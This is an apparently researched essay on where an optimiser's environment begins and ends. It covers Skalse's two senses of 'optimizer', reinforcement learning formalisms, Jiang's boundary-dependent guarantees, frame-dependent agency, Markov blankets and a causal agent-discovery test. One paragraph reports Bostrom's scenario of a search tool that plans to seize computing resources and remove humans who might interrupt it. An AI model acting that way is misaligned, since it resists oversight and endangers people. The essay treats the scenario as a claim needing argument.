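# Defining an optimiser's environment by what it affects

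## What is an optimiser's environment, and why define it by effects?

Broadly, an optimiser is a system that finds or brings about the best option it can by some standard. Route planners, timetabling software and people can all qualify. Writers on artificial intelligence usually describe such a system as acting on an environment, meaning roughly whatever lies outside the system and responds to it. For a chess program, the rules of chess settle that the environment is the board and the opponent's replies. The description is harder to apply to a program on a physical computer that draws current, gives off heat and sends results to people who then act on them. It is hard to say, without making an arbitrary choice, where such a program stops and its environment begins, or how far that environment extends. In 2019 a commenter on an internet forum suggested avoiding this difficulty by thinking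 about whatever the optimiser affects.

### Two senses of the word

The comment was a reply to Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), which distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimizer_1 is a system that solves a computational optimisation problem. Another essay, *The ground of optimization*, describes such a problem as an objective function to maximise or minimise and a feasible region in which to look for the answer. An optimizer_2 is a system that optimises its environment, meaning it systematically pushes that environment in some direction. Skalse counts human beings as optimizer_2s.

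His example of an optimizer_1 that is not an optimizer_2 is a linear program solver. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. One example is to maximise 3x + 2y when x and y are not negative, x is at most 3, and x + y is at most 4. The answer is x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11. Suppose somebody connects the solver to a reinforcement learning task, in which a program repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward. The task might be to steer a cart to the far side of a room, with x setting the number of steps to the left and y the number of steps forward. If the solver works on a new, unrelated linear program at each turn, the cart wanders about the room even though each answer is optimal.

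Skalse says the solver's output does not steer the environment in any particular direction unless someone does the wiring in an especially creative way. This condition matters because an engineer could write the layout of the room and the position of the far wall into the constraints and the objective, and the answers would then steer the cart. One participant in the discussion under Skalse's post made the same point about SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. If someone encoded the dynamics of the world as a formula and asked for the actions that achieve a goal, the solver would look like an optimizer_2. When asked about a solver that only found such plans and did not carry them out, the same participant leaned towards calling it an optimizer_1 instead.

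The opposite case is a simple tabular learning agent. It keeps a table that estimates, for each pair of situation and action, the reward that tends to follow. At each step the agent looks up its situation, usually takes the action with the highest entry, and then adjusts that entry based on the reward it received. After enough trials the cart goes to the far side of the room from almost any starting point. Skalse calls this agent an optimizer_2 but not an optimizer_1, because it runs no internal optimisation algorithm. This holds if "optimisation algorithm" means a search through candidate solutions to a stated problem, which the agent never carries out. On a broader definition, picking the largest of four entries could count as one, since it is a very small maximisation.

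Whether a system is an optimizer_1 therefore depends on the computation inside it, while whether it is an optimizer_2 depends on what happens around it. Philip Agre and Ian Horswill (1997) made a similar distinction in *Lifeworld Analysis*, stressing that a policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, models an agent's behaviour without specifying the process that produces it. One participant in Skalse's discussion preferred a definition by mechanism, which they considered generally more useful, and proposed to reserve "agent" for an optimiser that searches over what its own action should be. The tabular agent would then no longer count as an agent, however reliably it moved the cart. Another participant thought that Skalse had found the same division, perhaps in a more focused form, as *Selection vs Control*, an essay that splits the notion of an optimiser into two clusters.

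Skalse insisted on the distinction because of an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers software that people use only as a tool, and suggests that a sufficiently sophisticated search for solutions might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and removing anyone or anything that might interrupt it, including humans. In Skalse's reading, Bostrom starts with a powerful optimizer_1 and ends with an optimizer_2 without explaining the step between them. Skalse did not claim that the step never happens, only that it has to be argued for.

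To judge whether a system has taken that step, one has to know what its environment is. Skalse's post gives no general definition. For a reinforcement learning agent, he refers to whatever environment the agent runs in, and a participant asked what the environment of a SAT solver is. If it is the list of variables to which the solver assigns values, the solver is an optimizer_2, because it pushes that list very systematically towards a satisfying assignment. An ordinary SAT solver would not qualify if its environment were the room containing the computer, since it does not push the room towards any particular state. The solver's category therefore depends on the choice of environment, which also partly explains some of the disagreement in the thread, including over the claim that every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2.

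### The formal answer

Reinforcement learning does have an exact definition of an environment. In the version of Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, it begins with an interface, a pair of countable sets (A, O). The members of A are actions, of which there must be at least two, and the members of O are observations, of which there must be at least one. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and H is the set of all histories, including the empty one. Two functions complete the picture:

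- an environment is a function e : H × A → Δ(O), where Δ(O) is the set of probability distributions over observations;
- an agent is a function λ : H → Δ(A), where Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions.

A heating controller, for example, might have the actions "on" and "off" and the observations "cold", "mild" and "warm". Suppose it has switched the heating on, observed "cold", left the heating on, and observed "mild". The agent function takes this history and might return a probability of 0.9 for "off" and 0.1 for "on". If the action is "off", the environment function takes the history and this action and might return a probability of 0.7 for "mild" and 0.3 for "cold". The action and the observation that follows are added to the history, and the cycle repeats.

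The definition is general enough to cover both agents that see the full state of their surroundings and agents that see only part of it. Because the probabilities may depend on the entire history, it also covers surroundings where early events affect much later ones. It makes Skalse's remark about learning agents precise, because once the interface is specified, it is clear which function the agent faces.

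But the interface must be chosen first, and the formalism doesn't specify which one. A linear program solver counts as an agent in this sense once somebody declares that the problems it receives are observations and the solutions it prints are actions. Somebody else could declare that the observations are bytes arriving from memory and the actions are bytes going back, which would make the rest of the computer part of the environment. Both declarations satisfy the definition. Abel and colleagues acknowledge a similar freedom with reward. Their framing allows the reward function to be inside the agent, or the reward to arrive as a special number within each observation.

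The standard definition is also limited for anyone who wants to know what a program does to the world, because it leaves out effects that make no difference to the agent's later observations. In this formalism an environment is a function, with no location or extent. If the heating also warms the neighbour's flat through the wall, and that warmth never alters a reading on the controller's thermometer, the neighbour's flat is not part of e. Two buildings that return the same observations with the same probabilities are a single environment, even if the neighbour's flat is overheated in only one of them. This is not a fault in a theory of learning, because an agent can learn only from differences that reach it.

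### Where an environment begins and ends

Agre and Horswill wanted to describe surroundings in a way that would help designers build agents. They began with the ordinary meaning of "environment", which is the fairly stable set of circumstances around an individual. They write that "my environment starts where I leave off", perhaps at the skin, but that it has no clear end. Even distant circumstances belong to a person's environment if they affect that person's life, for example by telephone.

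The remark contains two boundaries. The inner one separates the optimiser from its environment, and Agre and Horswill tentatively suggest the skin. The outer one separates the environment from the rest of the world, and they suggest no candidate for it. Both are hard to draw for a computer program. It has no skin, and it might end at its own instructions, the memory it uses, the processor or the casing of the machine. The outer boundary is hard to place because a network connection extends the program's reach, as a telephone extends a person's.

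Agre and Horswill also describe an older approach, from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that leaves out physical surroundings almost entirely. Newell and Simon described a "task environment", the formal structure of choices and outcomes that an agent meets in solving a problem. Agents with different senses and different sets of possible actions therefore have different task environments, even when their surroundings and goals are identical. Agre and Horswill found this useful for analysing tasks and thought it suited logic and chess, where the objects are purely formal. But they objected that it blurred the difference between the agent and the world, and left unclear whether problem solving happens wholly in the mind or through physical interactions with uncertain outcomes.

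The telephone example already defines a person's environment by effects, but these are the effects of distant events on the person, much as observations pass from environment to agent in the formal definition. The 2019 comment reversed the direction, defining the environment by what the optimiser affects.

### The proposal

The commenter had first asked Skalse how a SAT solver could be an optimiser, since no number seemed to go up or down. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers do work by optimising, for instance by trying to satisfy as many clauses of the formula as possible. The commenter accepted most of this, but wrote that it was hard to define "environment" non-arbitrarily and easier to think about "everything this optimizer affects". The commenter added that, in theory, one could list everything a given optimiser affects at a given moment.

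The commenter then objected that the list's contents depend on what happens to be around the optimiser. They imagined a rig in which starting the optimiser's code immediately causes a power surge and blows a fuse. With such a rig, every optimiser changes its environment while optimising, including the linear program solver and the tabular agent. A program that only printed the date would blow the fuse too. The blown fuse is a real effect, but it comes from the wiring, so it doesn't show whether the program is an optimizer_1, an optimizer_2 or neither.

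The commenter anticipated that someone defending Skalse might say an optimizer_2 would purposely choose an action that affects the environment, especially if the action maximised its reward, whereas an optimizer_1 would not have such an action available. The commenter granted that the type of optimiser may constrain the available actions, but argued that a list of actions does not determine their effects, which still depend on details such as the programming language and the hardware. The commenter admitted to still being confused and allowed that Skalse might have made a good distinction anyway.

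That is the entire proposal, which is only a few sentences long. It has no definition of "affects" and no rule for how far to follow a chain of effects or how small an effect can be and still count. Every more exact version below is either the work of other writers or a reconstruction made for this report, so the commenter is not responsible for it.

Even in this rough form, the idea supplies a criterion for the environment's outer boundary, which Agre and Horswill did not have. The environment extends as far as the optimiser's effects do. The idea does not supply a criterion for the inner boundary, because one has to pick out "this optimizer" before asking what it affects. Depending on how one picks it out, the heat of the processor is either an effect on the environment or an event inside the optimiser.

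### Intervention and baseline

One thing affects another if changing the first would change the second. When a flat's radiator is hot, the weather is usually cold, so a visitor who finds it hot can reasonably expect frost outside. Yet switching the radiator on in July produces no frost. Switching it on is an intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside instead of just observing it. Causal modellers write this as do(X = x), here do(radiator = on). The radiator's effects are the things that change under the intervention, such as the temperature of the room. Frost is only correlated with the radiator being hot, because cold weather leads people to turn the heating on.

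An effect also has to be measured against a baseline, which is the alternative used for comparison. Suppose a radiator brings a room to 21 degrees on a winter evening. If the room would have stayed at 16 degrees with no heating, the radiator makes a difference of five degrees. If the tenant would otherwise have heated the room to 20 degrees with a fan heater, the difference is one degree. Both figures are correct, and we can't choose between them by reading the thermometer, because it shows 21 degrees either way.

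Whether the optimiser affects the commenter's fuse also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that nobody starts the program, the fuse blows only in the actual case, so it counts as affected. If the baseline is that somebody starts a different program in the same rig, the fuse blows in both cases and doesn't count, even though the rig, the program and the fuse haven't changed.

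## Why is there no single correct line between an agent and its environment?

To compare a world where an optimiser runs with one where it doesn't, we have to know which parts of the world are the optimiser. Reinforcement learning has a textbook rule for drawing this inner boundary.

### The textbook rule

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, meaning to any value it chooses, as part of its environment. The line marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge" (chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes"). For example, a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube remains part of their environment despite that knowledge.

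When a robot arm picks up objects, the arm's position is outside the agent, because it depends on the load, on friction and on where the arm was a moment ago. The motors are outside too, since the same voltage does not always produce the same speed. The agent can choose the voltage command at will, so the line falls between the program that issues the command and the motor that receives it. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as environment, and treat an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs the same way. They also put the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

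A strict reading of the rule puts even a program's own memory outside the agent. The tabular learning agent that steers a cart across a room can't fill its table with arbitrary numbers, because its update rule determines each new entry. The operating system may not give it more memory, and a fault in another program may overwrite what it has. Sutton and Barto in effect place some memory outside the agent, since they allow the state, which the agent receives from outside, to include memories of past sensations. If the whole table is part of the environment, only the step that picks an action is left as the agent. That step also runs on a processor following fixed instructions, so it is hard to find anything that the program controls absolutely.

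Leaving the memory inside the line also has a drawback. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes a set-up in which only observations go in and only actions come out. A psychedelic mushroom violates this boundary because it alters the eater's thinking directly, not through the senses. A faulty program that overwrites the learning agent's table does the same if the table is inside the line, and the model cannot represent this event. Drawing the line so that the table is outside makes the event an ordinary change in the environment, which a designer worried about memory faults may prefer.

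Sutton and Barto write that the line can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines where it goes. In their example of a bioreactor, a heated vat of nutrients and bacteria, the actions are target temperatures, and the devices used to reach those targets are part of the environment. In an exercise on driving, they list four possible sets of actions: pressing the pedals and turning the wheel, applying torque to the tyres, twitching muscles, or choosing where to go. They then ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one location for the line or whether the choice is free, and leave the answer to the reader.

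Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* says that an agent consists of a body and a controller, which puts a robot's motors inside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) counts a camera as part of the environment, although the agent's designer chooses it. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. This fits the rule about control, since a learner driver chooses how hard to press the brake, while an experienced driver may choose to stop at the line.

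### One learner, two guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that differences in where the line is drawn can change the guarantees of a learning theory, so they are more than differences in wording.

His opening example is a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. The screen image is high-resolution, so designers commonly shrink it before passing it to a neural network. One can say that the environment sends small pictures, or that it sends large pictures and the agent shrinks them. Either way, the network receives the same pixels and outputs the same moves.

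The quantity the network is supposed to learn, Q*(s, a), depends on where the line is drawn, so an instruction to learn it is incomplete without specifying the line. Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The situation s is a large picture if the shrinking is part of the agent, and a small one if it is part of the environment. Two large pictures that shrink to the same small picture may have different Q* values for the same action, but the small picture has only one.

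Jiang works out the consequences in a contextual bandit, a task that lasts one step. The learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward. It has a fixed set of candidate functions, each of which predicts the reward from the context and the action. From past data it selects the candidate with the smallest average squared error, and then in each context takes the action for which this candidate predicts the most. A standard kind of guarantee for such a learner is

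v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- v is the expected reward of the learner's policy, and v* is that of the best policy;
- C describes how well the data cover the actions, since each action must have a probability of at least 1/C in every context;
- ε is an upper limit on how much more squared error the selected candidate has than the best candidate;
- ε_approx is the average squared distance between the true expected reward and the candidate closest to it.

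Suppose two contexts, A and B, occur equally often. The only action yields 1 in A and 0 in B, and the only candidate function always predicts 0.5. For example, A and B could be two screens that differ in a single pixel, which disappears when the image shrinks.

If the shrinking is part of the agent, the environment has two contexts, with true expected rewards of 1 and 0. The candidate is off by 0.5 in each, so ε_approx is ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.25. C is 1 because there is one action, and ε is 0 because there is one candidate. The best policy earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

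If the shrinking is part of the environment, the agent faces a single context, in which the action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The candidate correctly predicts the true expected reward of 0.5, so ε_approx is now 0. Nothing else has changed, and the guarantee is 0.5.

Rewards here are never negative, so a guarantee of at least −0.5 adds no information. The learner earns 0.5 under both descriptions because it has only one possible action. Jiang points this out, and uses the example only to show that the usual theory treats two versions of the same problem inconsistently. He adds that a better bound of the same kind would not help, because any bound that subtracts a penalty for the candidate's misfit will fall below 0.5 in the two-context version.

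### Jiang's answer

The position of the line makes no difference to the learner, which uses a context only as input to a candidate function that returns a number. In the example, that number is 0.5 for every data point and the reward is 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 0.25. Moving the shrinking from one side of the line to the other changes none of these figures.

Jiang proposes to restrict the analysis in the same way, so that its assumptions refer to contexts and actions only through the outputs of the candidate functions, averaged over data that could arise naturally. He concedes that this condition is not perfectly rigorous, but considers it a useful guide.

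The usual analysis assumes realizability, which means that one of the candidates equals Q* in every context. Jiang instead assumes that there is a candidate f* whose average prediction equals the average reward under every candidate's policy. He also assumes that if another candidate has a larger squared error on the data than f*, the excess equals that candidate's average squared distance from f*. The guarantee becomes v ≥ v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is the expected reward of the policy based on f*. In the bandit, the average prediction and the average reward are both 0.5 and there are no other candidates, so the guarantee is 0.5 wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn.

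The requirement about squared errors is needed because the learner may not select a candidate that is right only on average. Jiang gives a case in which the reward is 0.5 in both contexts. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is correct on average but has a squared error of 0.25. Another predicts 0.6 in both, which is wrong on average but has a squared error of only 0.01, so the learner would select it.

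He extends the method to fitted Q-iteration, a learning algorithm for tasks with many steps. For the bandit, he also proves that, under his assumptions, the new guarantee is at least as tight as the old one when ε is at most half of ε_approx. He doesn't advise giving up analyses that depend on the boundary, since their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

### What else depends on the line

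The expected reward of a fixed policy, from a given distribution of starting points, is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, because one can run the policy many times and average the results. But Jiang lists the best policy and the reward it earns among the quantities that do depend on the boundary.

A simplified version of an example in his appendix, with invented numbers, shows why. A task ends in state A or state B. In A, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing, and in B the rewards are reversed. The agent first chooses between two routes, one that leads to A nine times in ten and another that leads there six times in ten. An agent that can see which state it has reached always presses the correct button and gets 1 by either route. An agent that can't see the state gets at most 0.9 on average, by taking the first route and pressing the left button. Whether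 the agent can see the state depends on whether a step that hides it counts as part of the environment or part of the agent, so the highest achievable reward may be 1 or 0.9 in the same physical set-up.

The better-informed agent would also be a poor teacher. It has no reason to prefer the first route, and its choice of button depends on something the learner cannot see. Jiang concludes that demonstrations from an optimal agent can be completely useless to a learner with a less informative boundary.

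He sees a risk of this in work by Guo and colleagues, who in 2014 trained neural networks to imitate a program based on Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search tries out many continuations from the current state, so it has to return to that state repeatedly. It is convenient to do this by copying the computer's memory and restoring it each time. But the copy may include the pseudorandom number generator, the routine that produces the game's apparently random events. Restoring the generator means that the same moves always have the same results, although those results still appear random from the screen, which is the network's only input. More generally, one can redescribe any reinforcement learning problem so that all the random draws happen at the start and are part of the environment's initial state. So even whether an environment responds at random depends on where one draws the line.

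Jiang's Proposition 10 shows that data may not be enough to tell which description satisfies the usual assumptions. Suppose there are a very large number of contexts, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and a single candidate that always predicts 0.5. In one world, every reward is a fresh coin flip, so the candidate is exactly right. In the other, each context has a fixed reward, set beforehand by a coin flip, so the candidate is wrong by 0.5 everywhere. A finite sample will hardly ever contain the same context twice, and without a repetition the two worlds produce data that look the same. For any sample size, with enough contexts, every possible test is arbitrarily close to guessing. Drawing repeatedly from the same context would soon distinguish the two worlds, but ordinary data collection doesn't allow that.

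### The text of the program and the formal definition

One might hope to find the line in the program itself. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, doubts that it is always there. His subject is whether such programs deserve moral consideration, and he asks which parts of the code are the agent and which are the environment. He finds this unclear especially when the program is one series of commands, without separate objects. A game-playing program might repeat these steps:

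1. Read the picture on the screen.
2. Shrink it.
3. Estimate the value of each available move.
4. Choose the best move, or occasionally a random one.
5. Advance the game by one frame.
6. Compute the reward.
7. Adjust the estimates.

Step 3 looks like part of the agent and step 5 like part of the environment. Step 2, Jiang's example, could belong to either. Step 6 is outside the agent by Sutton and Barto's rule, even though the same processor carries it out. A programmer could split the script into objects named "agent" and "environment" and put the shrinking in either one without changing a single move, so the labels would reflect the programmer's decision. Tomasik thinks we draw conceptual boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable because doing so helps us describe what is going on.

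Defining agents and environments as functions doesn't settle where the line goes either, or even which side of it is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a paper about measuring influence in both directions, uses a version of this definition in which the agent function and the environment function have the same form. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

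We can swap the agent and the environment in the heating controller example by treating the controller's temperature readings as the building's actions and its switching as what the building observes. The building then satisfies the definition of an agent. This sounds odd because we think only the controller has a purpose, but the definition doesn't require a purpose. Adding a reward would break the symmetry only after somebody had decided whether the reward was for the controller or the building.

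### Agency and reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from where the line falls to whether a system is an agent at all. They describe agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is close to what Skalse means by an optimizer_2. Following earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, they require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior commitment that the system itself does not determine. Together, the four commitments make up a reference frame.

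Where we draw the line between an agent and its environment can depend on what the agent is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. When the person uses it to feel their way through a dark room, they notice the furniture at the far end, so it is natural to put the stick inside the line, as part of what they act and observe with. If they stop to check the stick for cracks, it is more natural to put it outside. We have a similar choice with a thermostat, where we could draw the line around just the sensor and the switch or include the boiler as well.

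To be the source of its actions, a system must do more than be moved by outside forces. A bird flapping its wings qualifies, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on work on finding agents in causal models, where the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

An observer can too easily find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock rolling downhill fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum of zero. To exclude such empty goals, the observer has to add a principle, for example that a goal counts only if it helps to explain the behaviour.

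Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise adapts in one sense, because its output changes with the temperature. In another sense it doesn't, because it always responds to a given reading in the same way.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. To prove that a system's agency depends on the frame, one would need a frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one. Showing that each condition depends on the frame isn't enough, because a system might, for example, fail to adapt in every frame where it has a goal. It would then lack agency in all frames.

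A working thermostat seems to be an agent in one frame but not in another with the same boundary. Suppose the line in both frames goes around the sensor and the switch, the switch controls the boiler in the causal model, and "keep the room at 20 degrees" counts as a goal because it predicts what the device does. The thermostat is then an agent if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Agreeing on the line would therefore not be enough to settle whether it is an agent.

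The paper cites Jiang's Proposition 10 to show that the optimal policy and other quantities depend on the boundary, but that proposition is about whether data can verify an assumption. Jiang argues for the dependence elsewhere in his paper, so the claim still stands.

Later writing has mostly accepted this relativity. The forum essay *a phylogeny of agents* discusses the thesis using the example of an ant colony, and notes that financial markets and language models also look like different things to different observers. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the division between the variables a causal model explains and those it takes as given is specific to each agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint on agenthood, judges systems relative to several stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and over what period to look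 for its effects. It denies that this is an arbitrary observer effect, because the choices are part of specifying the model. It compares systems only under matching choices.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that when researchers model agents from outside, their interpretation may vary with the level of agency they assume. It looks instead for laws that a system follows as a whole and that are independent of the laws of its parts. If such laws exist, they would give an observer less freedom in drawing the line between agent and environment. But the observer would apparently still have to choose which whole to examine, and at what level of detail.

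### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

The 2019 commenter wrote that it was hard to define "environment" non-arbitrarily. Calling a line arbitrary can mean that several lines are admissible and only our purposes make one of them correct. It can also mean that it makes no difference which line we choose. A choice can be arbitrary in the first sense but not the second. For example, we can measure the height of a roof from sea level or from the street, and neither starting point is the true one. The figure still depends on which we use, and anyone who mixes the two will make mistakes. However, the distance from the roof to the ceiling below it is the same in both systems.

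The evidence supports the claim that no single position for the inner boundary is privileged. Sutton and Barto put a robot's motors outside the agent while another textbook puts its body inside, and both descriptions are usable. Jiang's two bandits are the same problem for the learner. This does not prove that no principle could single out one line, and researchers have looked for such a principle, for instance through causal experiments or through Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically screen a system off from everything else. Some lines also suit a given task better than others. Sutton and Barto note that an agent meant to learn fast and smooth arm movements has to control the motors directly, so a line that lets it give only broad instructions would suit that task badly.

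Where the line is drawn matters. Moving it changes Jiang's guarantee from 0.5 to −0.5, and can change which policy is best and whether an expert's demonstrations are useful. Only the moves that a given learner makes and the average reward that a given policy earns stay the same wherever the line is drawn.

A list of everything an optimiser affects depends on where the observer draws the line between the optimiser and its environment. Suppose a SAT solver runs for a minute, writes to memory, warms the processor and prints an assignment that satisfies its formula. If the solver is the whole computer, the memory writes are internal events, and its effects are the printed answer and the heat that escapes from the casing. If the solver is only its instructions, the memory is part of the environment, and the solver affects its environment before it prints anything. Two observers could agree on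 every physical event and still give different lists.

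## Can the line be discovered or done without?

The two observers of the SAT solver could settle their disagreement if some method found the inner boundary by examining the solver itself. Some researchers have tried to find this boundary with statistics or causal experiments. Others have worked out the mathematics of moving the boundary, or modelled agents without one. These proposals narrow the observer's freedom, but each depends on making some other choice first.

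### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values of those variables, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside any better.

Suppose a heating controller has a temperature sensor and a memory that holds one word. The weather is equally likely to be cold or mild. The sensor reports it correctly nine times in ten, and the memory stores the report correctly nine times in ten. In cold weather, the memory holds "cold" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in mild weather with probability 0.18, so the memory and the weather are correlated. But if we know that the sensor reads "cold", the memory holds "cold" with probability 0.9 whatever the weather. The sensor reading is therefore a Markov blanket, with the memory inside and the weather outside.

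The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to represent the boundaries of agents, as part of a theory called the free energy principle. Their appeal is that they are defined by statistical independence, which doesn't depend on anybody's view of what the controller is for. However, a system usually has several blankets. If the weather reaches the sensor only through the temperature of the room, then the room temperature is also a blanket, with the sensor inside it. Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the boundary in living agents is neither unique nor stationary. He sees this as support for the view that minds extend into the body and its surroundings, but if he is right, Markov blankets don't give a single line between an agent and its environment.

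Time also complicates matters. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time. A real controller warms the room it later measures, and it may remember yesterday's reading. Today's reading no longer separates that memory from the weather, because the stored reading carries extra information about how cold it has been. We could restore the separation by adding all past readings and heating commands to the blanket, but the boundary would then be a record of everything that has passed in or out, not a physical surface like a skin or a casing.

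Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to inferring physical boundaries from statistics. They trace the concept of a Markov blanket from its standard use in Bayesian networks to Friston's theory, and find that two uses of it are persistently confused. A blanket can be a tool for inference, which helps a modeller decide what information is relevant, or it can mark where an agent physically ends. The controller's probabilities support only the first use, since they are the same whether we count the sensor as part of the controller or part of the room.

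Even a unique Markov blanket would not be enough to identify an agent. A rock is not an agent, yet it has reasonably clear boundaries, as the forum essay *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out.

### An agent that moves

Demski (2023) raises a further objection in the forum post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, and credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. The argument starts from a purely physical model of the world, with variables for what is at each place at each moment. A blanket in this model is a fixed set of these variables. We can draw one around an agent that stays still or moves predictably, but almost everything we would call an agent moves in response to its surroundings.

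For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn left at a fork if it hears a noise and right otherwise. If we draw the blanket around the left corridor, it contains no robot when there is no noise. If we draw it around both corridors, it always contains a stretch of floor that isn't the robot. We can't solve this by waiting to see which way the robot goes, because whether something is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once we know all the values, there is nothing left to learn, so any set of variables counts as a blanket.

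One solution Demski considered is to give the model a variable for the robot at each moment, wherever it is. But a modeller who can do that has already identified the robot and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

A commenter called John replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had assumed that a blanket must be a cut through a graph of causes, but any quantity that makes the inside and outside independent will do, including one calculated from many physical variables. Demski gave the examples of the temperature and lighting of an agent's skin. These are well defined even though the skin moves, and we can know that they form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski accepted the correction, and the post now has a note saying that its argument made an unnecessary assumption about causal models.

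Demski also raised a problem with the correction. If the blanket no longer comes from a causal model, it is hard to say which of its variables carry inputs and which carry outputs. Another participant suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that interventions in the two models correspond. A list of effects seems to need something of this kind, because independence is symmetric and we can't use it to tell whether the optimiser changed the room or the room changed the optimiser.

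John's reply preserves the claim that an agent's boundary is a Markov blanket, but doesn't provide a way to find an unknown agent. Someone looking for one would still have to first supply the physical variables and their probabilities, then decide which quantities to calculate from those variables, and then choose among the many blankets that result.

### An experiment for finding agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

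In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. When an experimenter changes q to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left. The mouse would also switch if q stayed at 0.9 and p fell to 0.25, since it would then usually slip to the side it hadn't chosen.

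The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, along with a way to measure and set each one. Here they are the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.
2. Give each variable a "mechanism", a second variable that describes how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, that of X is p, and that of U is q.
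3. Look for causal arrows. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, hold all the rest fixed, set the first to different values and see whether the second changes. Do this for the mechanisms as well.
4. Test each arrow between mechanisms by cutting links. For an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, first stop W from affecting anything else and check that V's mechanism still responds. Then stop V from affecting anything else and check that the response disappears. An arrow that meets both conditions is "terminal".
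5. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's decision rule responds to both p and q, so there are two arrows to test. The arrow from q is terminal, because U has no further effects to cut and the mouse would have no reason to respond to q if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from p fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position made no difference to getting the cheese. The procedure therefore classifies D as a decision, U as a utility and X as only a means.

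The experimenter must also give the mouse a chance to learn about each change, for example by keeping the new p or q in place over many trials and recording the mouse's behaviour once it has settled. A mouse that learns only from earlier trials could not adapt to a change in the ice that lasted a single trial.

### What the experimenter chooses

The result of this test can depend on where we draw the inner boundary, because a system may adapt only if we draw it widely enough. Suppose somebody modifies a heater so that it cools the room. An installed thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the modification would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process of most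 reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary SAT solver. If we rewired the printer to print "false" for "true", the solver would compute the same assignment as before. Its programmers might well correct for the rewiring, so the solver and its programmers together could pass the test that the solver alone fails.

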